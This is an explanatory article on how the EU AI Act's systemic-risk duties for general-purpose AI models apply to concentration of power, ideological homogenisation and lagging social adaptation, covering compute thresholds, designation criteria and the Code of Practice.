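# Systemic risks from general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: concentration of power, ideological homogenisation and lagging social adaptation

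## The three risks and the law that applies to them

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of its rules concern finished products with a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers the large models underlying such products, and also requires the companies behind the most advanced ones to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", typically risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Researchers have also called three much slower developments systemic: power gathering in few hands, opinions across a population growing alike, and institutions failing to keep up with the changes AI brings. It is far less settled whether the duty extends to these developments and, if so, what a company would have to do about them.

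### One model under thousands of products

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", does a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted until the model responds usefully to text, images or other input. To turn it into a product, somebody has to add an interface, standing instructions and perhaps tools such as web search. Under the Act, the result is an AI system. The company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name is the provider. A company that builds a system on the model is a downstream provider.

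A general-purpose model is expensive to train, but once trained it can serve any number of customers. The provider usually sells access through an API, which lets another firm's software send the model requests and receive answers. Some providers instead release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Either way, unrelated firms end up relying on the same model. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which in the summer of 2023 was used in the chatbot ChatGPT, a language-learning app, an assistant for blind people, fraud detection at a payments company and the wealth-management arm of a large bank. It also cites a market map that listed over 800 applications of general-purpose models that July, up from 300 in January. These figures are now very old, but many firms still rely on the same model in this way.

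Downstream firms can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. The adapted version keeps much of the original's structure, along with its faults. Maham and Küspert argue that the developer may be the only party with the information, access and expertise to deal with those faults. The European Commission takes a similar position in its guidance, treating a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model as a provider only in exceptional cases.

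To illustrate the scale, suppose a hypothetical model (the "example model") has 200 billion parameters, was trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and has 12,000 business users and 40 million end users in the EU. If its provider changes how the model answers questions about rent control, the change reaches the customers of all 12,000 businesses without the businesses doing anything, except where a business has stayed on an older version or written its own instructions on the subject.

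### Where the three risks were first grouped

Maham and Küspert, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, published their report in July 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. The report maps nine risks for policymakers in three classes. The unreliability risks are discrimination; misinformation and privacy violations; and accidents. The misuse risks are cyber crime, biosecurity threats and politically motivated misuse. The systemic risks are the centralisation of economic power, which they paired with inequality; "ideological homogenization" through the values that developers build into models; and disruption when society cannot adapt as fast as the technology spreads. They reasoned that these systemic harms could occur even if a model were perfectly reliable and nobody misused it, because a few companies develop the models and everyone else adopts them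 very quickly.

**Economic power.** Training a leading model takes computing power, data and talent that few companies have. Those companies decide who gets access, on what terms, and how far customers may adapt the model. Running an application commercially also takes cloud computing, a market that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already led. If models replace workers, income moves from labour to the owners of models and applications. Maham and Küspert saw the same pattern between countries, because poorer countries have less capital and depend more on labour-intensive industry.

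Their heading combines inequality with market concentration, though either can occur without the other. Incomes could grow more unequal in a market with hundreds of competing developers, and a monopoly could coexist with fairly even wages. The heading also leaves out political control, and their map lists state surveillance under misuse. The term "concentration of power" means a growing share of economic or political control held by few companies, people or states. It includes inequality only so far as inequality bears on that control.

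**Ideological homogenisation.** Value embedding is how a developer's choices give a model particular values and leanings. After its initial training, a model reflects the text it was trained on. Developers then train it further, using either human raters who follow written guidelines or another model that applies a list of principles. Maham and Küspert argue that this second stage shifts influence from the training text to whoever writes the guidelines. Because no set of values is neutral and a handful of models reach a very large public, the judgements of a few developers could strongly influence what people think.

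Their evidence was thin, as one would expect in 2023. When Maham asked ChatGPT why rent caps are bad, it listed only reasons against them, but when she asked why they are good, it argued both sides. They also cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, came closest to the Greens. Both findings concern a model's leanings rather than its users' opinions. Even proof that users' opinions had shifted would not be enough to show homogenisation, which is a fall in the *spread* of values and opinions across a population. If everybody moved two points to the left, the average would change but the spread would stay the same.

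Maham and Küspert feared that providers would respond by tailoring models to each user's politics, and they counted the echo chambers that might follow as homogenisation "on a more individualized level". But such tailoring could well make the population as a whole less homogeneous, as people became more settled in their own views and more divided from one another.

**Outpaced adaptation.** The worry is that AI will change society faster than society can adapt. Retraining schemes and social safety nets may arrive after jobs have changed. Schools and universities were quick to ban ChatGPT, though the European University Association argued for adapting to it. Maham and Küspert also include mental health, citing people who had formed strong attachments to chatbot companions and were distressed when an update changed them.

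Lagging social adaptation is the loosest of their categories, because almost any harm from a fast-moving technology could fit it. They concede this when they write that slow adaptation makes the other risks worse too. "Adaptation lag" is narrower. It means the time between a change caused by AI and an adequate response by institutions, firms or people, and one could at least try to date its beginning and end.

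Maham and Küspert wanted a strong AI Act but did not think it could deal with these risks on its own. They also suggested redistributive policies, education programmes, industrial policy, research funding and international agreements. Their view is relevant to how much a duty on providers can achieve.

The grouping reached legal scholarship a year later, when Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) repeated the three classes in the introduction to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* as a summary of what could go wrong. They describe the systemic class as "centralisation of power, societal disruption, and ideological homogenisation", which broadens the claim by dropping the word "economic". They add one piece of evidence, a study of 14 language models which suggested that many popular systems are biased on sensitive political questions. From this they infer that such systems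 might bring certain ideologies into the mainstream and might also fuel division. These are opposing outcomes, and a study of models' answers cannot show which to expect.

### The same words in the Act

Gstrein and colleagues then quote the Act's definition of systemic risk, which gives the phrase a different meaning. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through downstream providers to users.

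Maham and Küspert sort risks by cause, while the legal test depends on what the model can do and how far the damage spreads. A biological weapon built with a model's help therefore counts as misuse on their map but is a standard example of systemic risk under the Act. *Recital 110* of the Act shows the same mismatch. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law without creating duties of their own, and this one gives a long, explicitly open list of systemic risks, most of which have a counterpart in the first two classes of the 2023 map.

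| Class in Maham and Küspert | Risks in the class | Nearest examples in Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Discrimination; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents | Harmful bias; false content; major accidents; problems of control |
| Misuse | Cyber crime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse | Offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; disinformation |
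| "Systemic" | Economic power and inequality; ideological homogenisation; outpaced adaptation | None by name; harm to democratic processes and to economic security comes closest |

A provider therefore does not have to assess a risk just because researchers call it systemic. A risk that is not on the list may still qualify, because the list is open. Each of the three risks has to meet the legal definition on its own merits.

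### How the rules came about, and when they apply

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it classified AI by use. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this to "intended purpose", a concept from product-safety law. A system's purpose helped decide whether it counted as high-risk, and that decided which safety requirements it had to meet. The scheme had no place for a model without a particular purpose, although OpenAI's GPT-3 had been out since June 2020. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (European Sources Online), and according to Maham and Küspert that position already contained direct rules for general-purpose AI. Boine and Rolnick say that policymakers noticed the gap after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the Council adopted its position six days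 after the launch, too soon for ChatGPT to have been the reason for those rules. ChatGPT did make the question urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for much more extensive duties, and in the autumn several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted its approach. Negotiators reached a deal in December after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours.

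The deal created two tiers of duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act identifies these models primarily by the amount of computation used to train them. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Act entered into force on 1 August that year.

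The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year ahead of the Act's general starting date. Lawmakers chose the earlier date because the technology was advancing and being adopted so quickly, according to Radel-Cormann (2025), *Early application of the AI Act*. Models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Under the powers listed in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it may demand information or access to a model for testing, require mitigation, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, carries out the enforcement.

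In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models (amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

### Four duties and one sequence

For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
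- assess possible systemic risks at Union level, with their sources, and mitigate them, whether they come from developing the model, marketing it or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

For slow social risks, the duty to assess and mitigate matters far more than the Act's other duties. Cybersecurity is only marginally relevant. The duty to report serious incidents covers events such as a death, a breach of fundamental-rights law or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so it would not capture a gradual convergence in Europeans' opinions. Adversarial testing can reveal a model's political leanings, but it cannot measure their effect on a population. The duty to assess also suits risks that take years to appear, because Recital 114 calls for evaluation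 before the model first goes on the market and continuous assessment throughout its life.

Article 55 does not specify how to carry out such an assessment, but the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out a method. The Code is voluntary, and providers that sign it can use it to show compliance. Those that do not sign must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed.

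Under the Code, a provider first identifies the systemic risks that its model may pose. Every signatory must consider four specified risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and determine whether there are others. The provider then uses tests of the model and outside evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each risk is. Next, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the provider mitigates it and assesses it again. Finally, it reports its reasoning and the result to the AI Office.

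Someone assessing concentration of power, homogenisation or adaptation lag goes through the same steps, but with more work at the start. They first have to establish whether Article 55 applies to the model and whether the feared effect meets the definition in Article 3(65). Only then is there a reason under the Act to trace how the model could cause the effect, measure it, judge whether it is tolerable and choose a remedy. If either answer is no, the risk may be just as real, but it has to be dealt with under other EU law.

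## Deciding whether a model falls under the systemic-risk rules

Article 55 applies only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model falls into that class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Most of the practical detail comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

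### The compute presumption

Capabilities are hard to measure in a way that both a company and a regulator will accept, especially before training has finished. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission uses a threshold a hundred times lower, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose at all.

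For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the guidelines give an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the example model:

6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25

That is 20% over the threshold, so the presumption applies.

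A provider may instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, Nvidia H100 chips run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, training the model would take about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips.

The provider may use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, the true figure could then be between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25, so it may be below the threshold. The provider must still notify the Commission, because the Commission applies the threshold to the estimate.

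### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts only the text that the model learned from. For the legal count, the European Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The figure of 1.2 × 10^25 omits, among other things, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its R1 model after the initial stage. If 1.2 × 10^25 were likewise 80% of the example model's training compute, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25.

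Synthetic data, or training text generated by a model, can add about as much compute. Unless the data are publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate them, including the compute spent on text it later discarded. Suppose a model of the same size, with 200 billion parameters, generated 10 trillion tokens and the provider kept the best 1 trillion. Generating a token takes only two operations per parameter, so this would add 2 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 4 × 10^24 operations.

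When providers calculate a model's compute for the legal count, they may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score answers. They may also leave out the compute used to train a large "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Much of a small model's ability can therefore come from compute that is not included in its total.

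The count also excludes compute used when the model runs, since it covers only work to improve the model before deployment. Newer "reasoning" models give better answers by working through a problem at length first, which adds nothing to training compute. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

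Under Article 52, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run begins. The provider of the example model would therefore notify the Commission before the model existed, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. Erben and colleagues think this early notice is useful as a warning but has limited value for judging risk.

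A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute use, because any later training it does counts towards the same model. The example model also remains the same model if the provider changes how it answers questions about rent control, so it needs no new classification, and the provider's duty to assess it continues.

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof and would normally try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or, before training, forecasts of them. The European Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not count as an argument, since a model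 that needs them still poses the risk. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments.

The provider of the example model would have a decent case. Its training compute is barely above the 10^25 threshold, and the guidelines treat "most advanced" as a moving standard. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a model just above the threshold would be unlikely to stand out for its size in late 2026. But even if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, it can still designate the model later on other grounds, and 40 million end users in the EU would make this model an obvious candidate.

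### Designation, and what 10,000 business users trigger

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. Those on size are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The others are the types of input and output, the model's capabilities (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its impact on the internal market through its reach, and the number of registered end users (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

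Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market because of its reach if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The example model has 12,000, so the presumption applies. Its 40 million end users also count, but the annex sets no threshold for them.

The presumption about business users has much less effect than the one about compute. It settles only one item on the Commission's list. It does not establish that the model has high-impact capabilities, put the model in the systemic-risk class or oblige the provider to notify anyone. In footnotes to its guidelines, the European Commission requires notification only for models that cross the compute threshold and for large modifications of models that already have high-impact capabilities. If the example model had used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, its provider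 could have passed 10,000 business users without acquiring any new duty until the Commission told it that the model had been designated.

It is debatable whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51 refers to "capabilities *or* an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that reach could be enough. But Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, and the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model because of its reach.

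A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine it.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

The European Commission considers a firm that fine-tunes a model to be the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

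For the example model, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to further training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. A firm that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If its modification uses more compute than the applicable figure, the firm must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

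The one-third rule is a poor fit for value embedding. A newspaper that fine-tuned the example model on 100 million tokens of its own editorials would use about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly one 33,000th of the compute that would make it a provider, so it would not become one under the rule, however partisan the resulting model. The rule is only indicative, so one could argue that the change in systemic risk was still significant. But the Commission's reason for the rule is that large amounts of compute bring significant changes, and a firm can give a model new opinions without making it much more capable.

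### Whether compute is the right test for social risks

The three social risks depend heavily on how many people and firms use a model, which training compute does not measure. Suppose a second model has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 2.4 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. It would be cheap to run, and a company might build it into a phone or a search engine with 100 million European users. Unless the Commission designated it, its provider would have only the basic duties of Article 53. The first model has fewer than half as many users but falls under the full regime.

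Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) make this objection most fully in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, one of six external studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 to inform how the Commission applies the Act. They argue that a chatbot shapes what its users learn and how they see it framed. Each conversation may matter little, but even without a frontier model or a malicious user, a slight bias repeated across millions of users can shift public debate, and a bias towards American culture could gradually make societies more alike.

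They expect such harms to be less severe than a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, but write that these harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". That claim is stronger than their evidence, because they infer it from models having biases and many people using them, and do not measure any change in what users believe. The inference does establish that a regulator looking for such effects should start with the most widely used models.

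Röttger and colleagues would define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only read an article it wrote. Every month, companies offering access to models would report how many users had sent more than a set number of requests to each one. The authority would add up the reports for each model and treat its reach as relevant to systemic risk if the total exceeded some threshold, probably in the millions. This would be a better measure than the Act's count of business users, which counts a dormant account the same as an app with five million customers. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

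Their proposal suits homogenisation best. A count of dependent businesses would also give some indication of concentration of power. The proposal would do little for adaptation lag because, as they point out, AI use in general disrupts labour markets, rather than any particular model. They also caution that regulating by reach would burden more companies, could draw attention away from dangerous capabilities, and would need a regulator with expertise in both, and that rules about bias would be politically contentious.

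Heim and Koessler (2024) give the standard defence of the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute correlates with capabilities and risk, that companies can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They want regulators to use it to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, add that compute correlates with cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. They also think the threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate any model it misses. User counts, unlike compute figures, are available only once a model is on the market, when its influence may already have spread.

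The threshold holds up well against these objections as a first filter for dangerous capabilities. For social risks, its defence depends almost entirely on the Commission's power to designate models that fall below it. A more capable model may attract more users, but nothing in the argument implies that influence over opinion rises in proportion to training compute. The small model on 100 million phones stays outside the regime until the Commission notices it and decides to designate it, and its provider has no duty to report how many users it has.

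Others object to compute even as a measure of capability. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises one-dimensional thresholds for departing from the Act's original technologically neutral approach. Another Joint Research Centre study, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining results from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. This would help identify small, efficient models that perform like large ones, but not mediocre models that are very widely used.

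### How many models are covered, and whether the threshold will move

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Other public statements give only a rough idea of the number. The European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the models came from "a handful of companies". Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months.

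The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. France and Germany were already pressing for a higher figure in July 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of Article 51 as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26, so that the regulator can concentrate on a manageable number of frontier models. One reason they give for lowering the threshold is that better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Their reasons for raising it are that the regulator has limited staff and that a once-dangerous capability may become less dangerous as society builds defences. The last reason assumes that adaptation is keeping up, which someone worried about adaptation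 lag would dispute.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26, the example model would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider would not have to notify the Commission because of its compute. The model would still have 12,000 business users and 40 million end users, but only a designation or a direct finding of high-impact capabilities could bring it under Article 55. A higher threshold would therefore make the designation criteria more important for social risks. However, the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold in its plans for 2026 and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

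## Deciding whether a social effect counts as a systemic risk

The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class has to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are only some of the harms a model might cause. The provider of the example model therefore needs to know whether customers' dependence on the model, a narrowing of users' opinions or a labour market that cannot adapt quickly enough counts as a systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the Act sets out the legal test, and the Code of Practice turns it into a procedure.

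### The definition, element by element

Article 3(2) defines a risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an effect that harms nobody is not a risk. A business that pays more because it cannot leave its supplier is harmed, and so is a translator who loses her income two years before a retraining scheme opens. Harm from homogenisation is harder to identify, because opinions can converge without making anyone worse off, as they would if more Europeans came to accept that vaccines do not cause autism. An assessor therefore has to name what a society loses when opinions converge, such as a policy option that people no longer consider.

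Article 3(65) also requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, to have a significant impact on the Union market, and to be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

Most of the argument is about the word "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings. On the narrowest, a risk is specific only if less advanced models do not pose that category of risk at all. Hardly any risk would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On the widest, the risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models share them. Producing fluent text would count as such a capability, so large-scale discrimination could qualify. On the middle reading, a risk is specific if the most advanced models make it significantly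 more probable or severe than other models do. A risk that is about the same for both does not count, however high it is.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the middle reading prevails, because it fits the Act's definition of risk and because Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, which implies that systemic risk is a matter of degree. They argue against the widest reading because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which would make little sense if any model that writes text had them.

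Their conclusion is persuasive, though the Code is not fully consistent with it. Its appendix lists specificity as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and lists "capability-dependent", meaning that the risk increases with capabilities, as a separate contributing characteristic. If specificity meant only that better models carry a higher level of risk, the contributing characteristic would add very little. A provider could cite this in favour of the narrowest reading, but the Code is voluntary and cannot change what the Act means.

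The impact on the Union market can come from the models' reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. A provider therefore cannot wait until a slow harm happens. Hacker and colleagues say "market" can be read narrowly, as commerce alone, or more broadly. The Act's legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise national rules for the internal market, and a provider could argue that a poorer public debate has no visible effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer the broader reading, which treats the Union market as a space created by law that includes fundamental rights. They concede that the wording does not settle the matter, because an assessor still has to show a market impact as well as the harm to rights. The choice matters mainly for homogenisation, since dependence on a supplier and job losses are economic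 effects on either reading.

Hacker and colleagues contrast vertical propagation, from a model into the products built on it, with horizontal propagation among users of a social platform. A leaning in the example model propagates along the value chain if it reaches people through the products of 12,000 firms, whereas an opinion that one user passes on to a neighbour does not.

Recital 110 provides some basis for counting all three risks as systemic, because its examples include harm to democratic processes and to economic security. It also says that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But it describes escalation as a "particular event" that sets off a chain reaction through a city, a field of activity or a community, and none of the three risks needs such an event. Recital 111 is no clearer, because it states that systemic risks "result from particularly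 high capabilities" but in the same sentence accepts significant market impact through reach as an alternative reason to consider that a model presents them.

### How the Code identifies risks

Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter, provided two routes in Measure 2.1. Signatories must include the four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For everything else, a signatory:

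1. lists risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic, using general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel;
2. analyses the nature and sources of each risk;
3. decides on that basis which of them are systemic risks.

The list starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five kinds of harm in the Act. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", which include risks from "concentration of power" but not ideological homogenisation or lagging social adaptation.

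A signatory that never considers concentration of power has ignored an example it committed to using, and the AI Office can ask why. For the other two risks, someone must first argue that they belong on the list. Homogenisation can be included under the examples of democratic processes or freedom of expression and information, and adaptation lag under economic security. Both can also be included directly as risks to society as a whole.

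A signatory to the Code of Practice has to consider concentration of power but may still conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model. The Code refers to risks *from* concentration of power, so the assessor has to identify a resulting harm and not just a large market share. Examples include customers being unable to switch providers or a government depending on one company for essential work.

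Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of systemic risks. The essential characteristics are the three elements of Article 3(65). There are also six contributing characteristics, and the Code does not require any minimum number of them. They are that the risk:

- increases with capabilities;
- increases with reach;
- can materialise quickly enough to outpace mitigations;
- can trigger other risks or chain reactions;
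- is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- can have a disproportionate impact although few actors or events set it off.

Concentration of power has most of these characteristics. Homogenisation does not happen quickly, but it increases with reach. A handful of people who write a model specification (a developer's written statement of how its model should behave) could affect millions. The item on speed comes close to describing adaptation lag itself.

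Appendix 1.3 then lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, divided into capabilities, propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways), and the circumstances of its release and use. Several bear on social risks: the ability to persuade, the number of business users and end users, the way the provider distributes the model, and the vulnerability of the social environment. The list does not include political leaning, and the nearest entries are discriminatory bias and misalignment with human values. However, the list is explicitly open, so a provider can add value embedding.

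The category of harmful manipulation does not already cover homogenisation. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that gives 40 million people the same mildly one-sided answer about rent control involves no strategy or target. The definition would apply if the provider had trained the model to move opinion before an election.

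Under Measure 2.2, the signatory writes scenarios for each risk it has identified, describing how the risk might materialise. The Code leaves their number and detail to judgement. For the example model, three could look like this:

- **Concentration of power:** the provider raises its prices by half, and a third of the 12,000 business users cannot switch within a year.
- **Ideological homogenisation:** a new version gives one-sided answers on rent control, most customers update automatically, and two years later surveys find fewer people at either end of the debate.
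- **Adaptation lag:** insurers replace most of their junior claims handlers within 18 months, while a public retraining scheme takes four years to open.

All three are invented, but each has a beginning, affected people and something to measure, which "harm to society as a whole" lacks.

### How the list changed between drafts

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, already contained a taxonomy of systemic risks, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, commented on that draft in *EU AI Act*. It objected that risks with better recent evidence would get too few resources, and warned against assessing them only at the level of the model, without regard to context.

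The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five compulsory risks. Four were close to the final ones, and the fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories also had to consider further risks, including "single points of failure", where whole systems rely on a few models, and any large-scale harm to democratic processes, economic stability or human agency. Neither list named concentration of power. The entry on single points of failure came closest, but it covers dependence only as a technical hazard and leaves out the power it gives the supplier.

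The second draft also gave the criteria the drafters had used to choose the compulsory risks. Besides the legal definition and the nature of the risk, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised it, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. Slow social effects do poorly on the last two criteria.

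The third draft, in March 2025, no longer included discrimination in the compulsory list. CDT, a digital-rights organisation, complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks included neither discrimination nor harm to privacy, although Recital 110 names both. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups objected that fundamental rights now appeared only "on an informational basis", in an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration".

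The final Code did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but its wording on other risks became firmer. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples, which now include concentration of power. The drafters also left out the requirements that providers be able to assess a risk and that others have already shown how to assess it. A signatory therefore cannot reject homogenisation just because there is no established test for it. Where data are too poor for a complete assessment, the Code invokes the precautionary principle and directs signatories to extrapolate from current adoption rates.

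### The case for a short list, and its critics

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter defended a narrow scope in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers because they consider the core of the definition to be that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. They asked the Commission to state clearly in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to such risks. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds the practical reason that providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures" and that the Measures should avoid unnecessary proxies.

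This is a serious argument. A provider can test whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack, repeat the test on the next model, and let the AI Office check the result. But if providers had to assess ideological homogenisation, each would choose its own topics, population and measure of how much views vary, and the AI Office would struggle to compare the results.

The argument supports a short *compulsory* list, but the Code also covers risks outside that list. The same drafters included concentration of power among the examples, even though it depends heavily on a model's reach. For risks outside the specified four, they also allowed acceptance criteria that are not based on a model's capabilities. They evidently expected signatories to identify some risks that capability tests alone could not capture.

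Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will happen much in practice. They call the absence of fundamental rights from the specified list a significant gap, and they consider the route through Measure 2.1 too uncertain to fill it. They also object to the Act's tying of systemic risk to the most advanced models. Less advanced models can do widespread harm, as image models that produce fake nudes have done, and a model can lose its systemic-risk status because better ones appear, even though people use it exactly as before. They would remove that tie from the definition and set separate thresholds for which providers bear the duties. This would make the law more coherent, but it requires an amendment and so does not help someone applying the present text.

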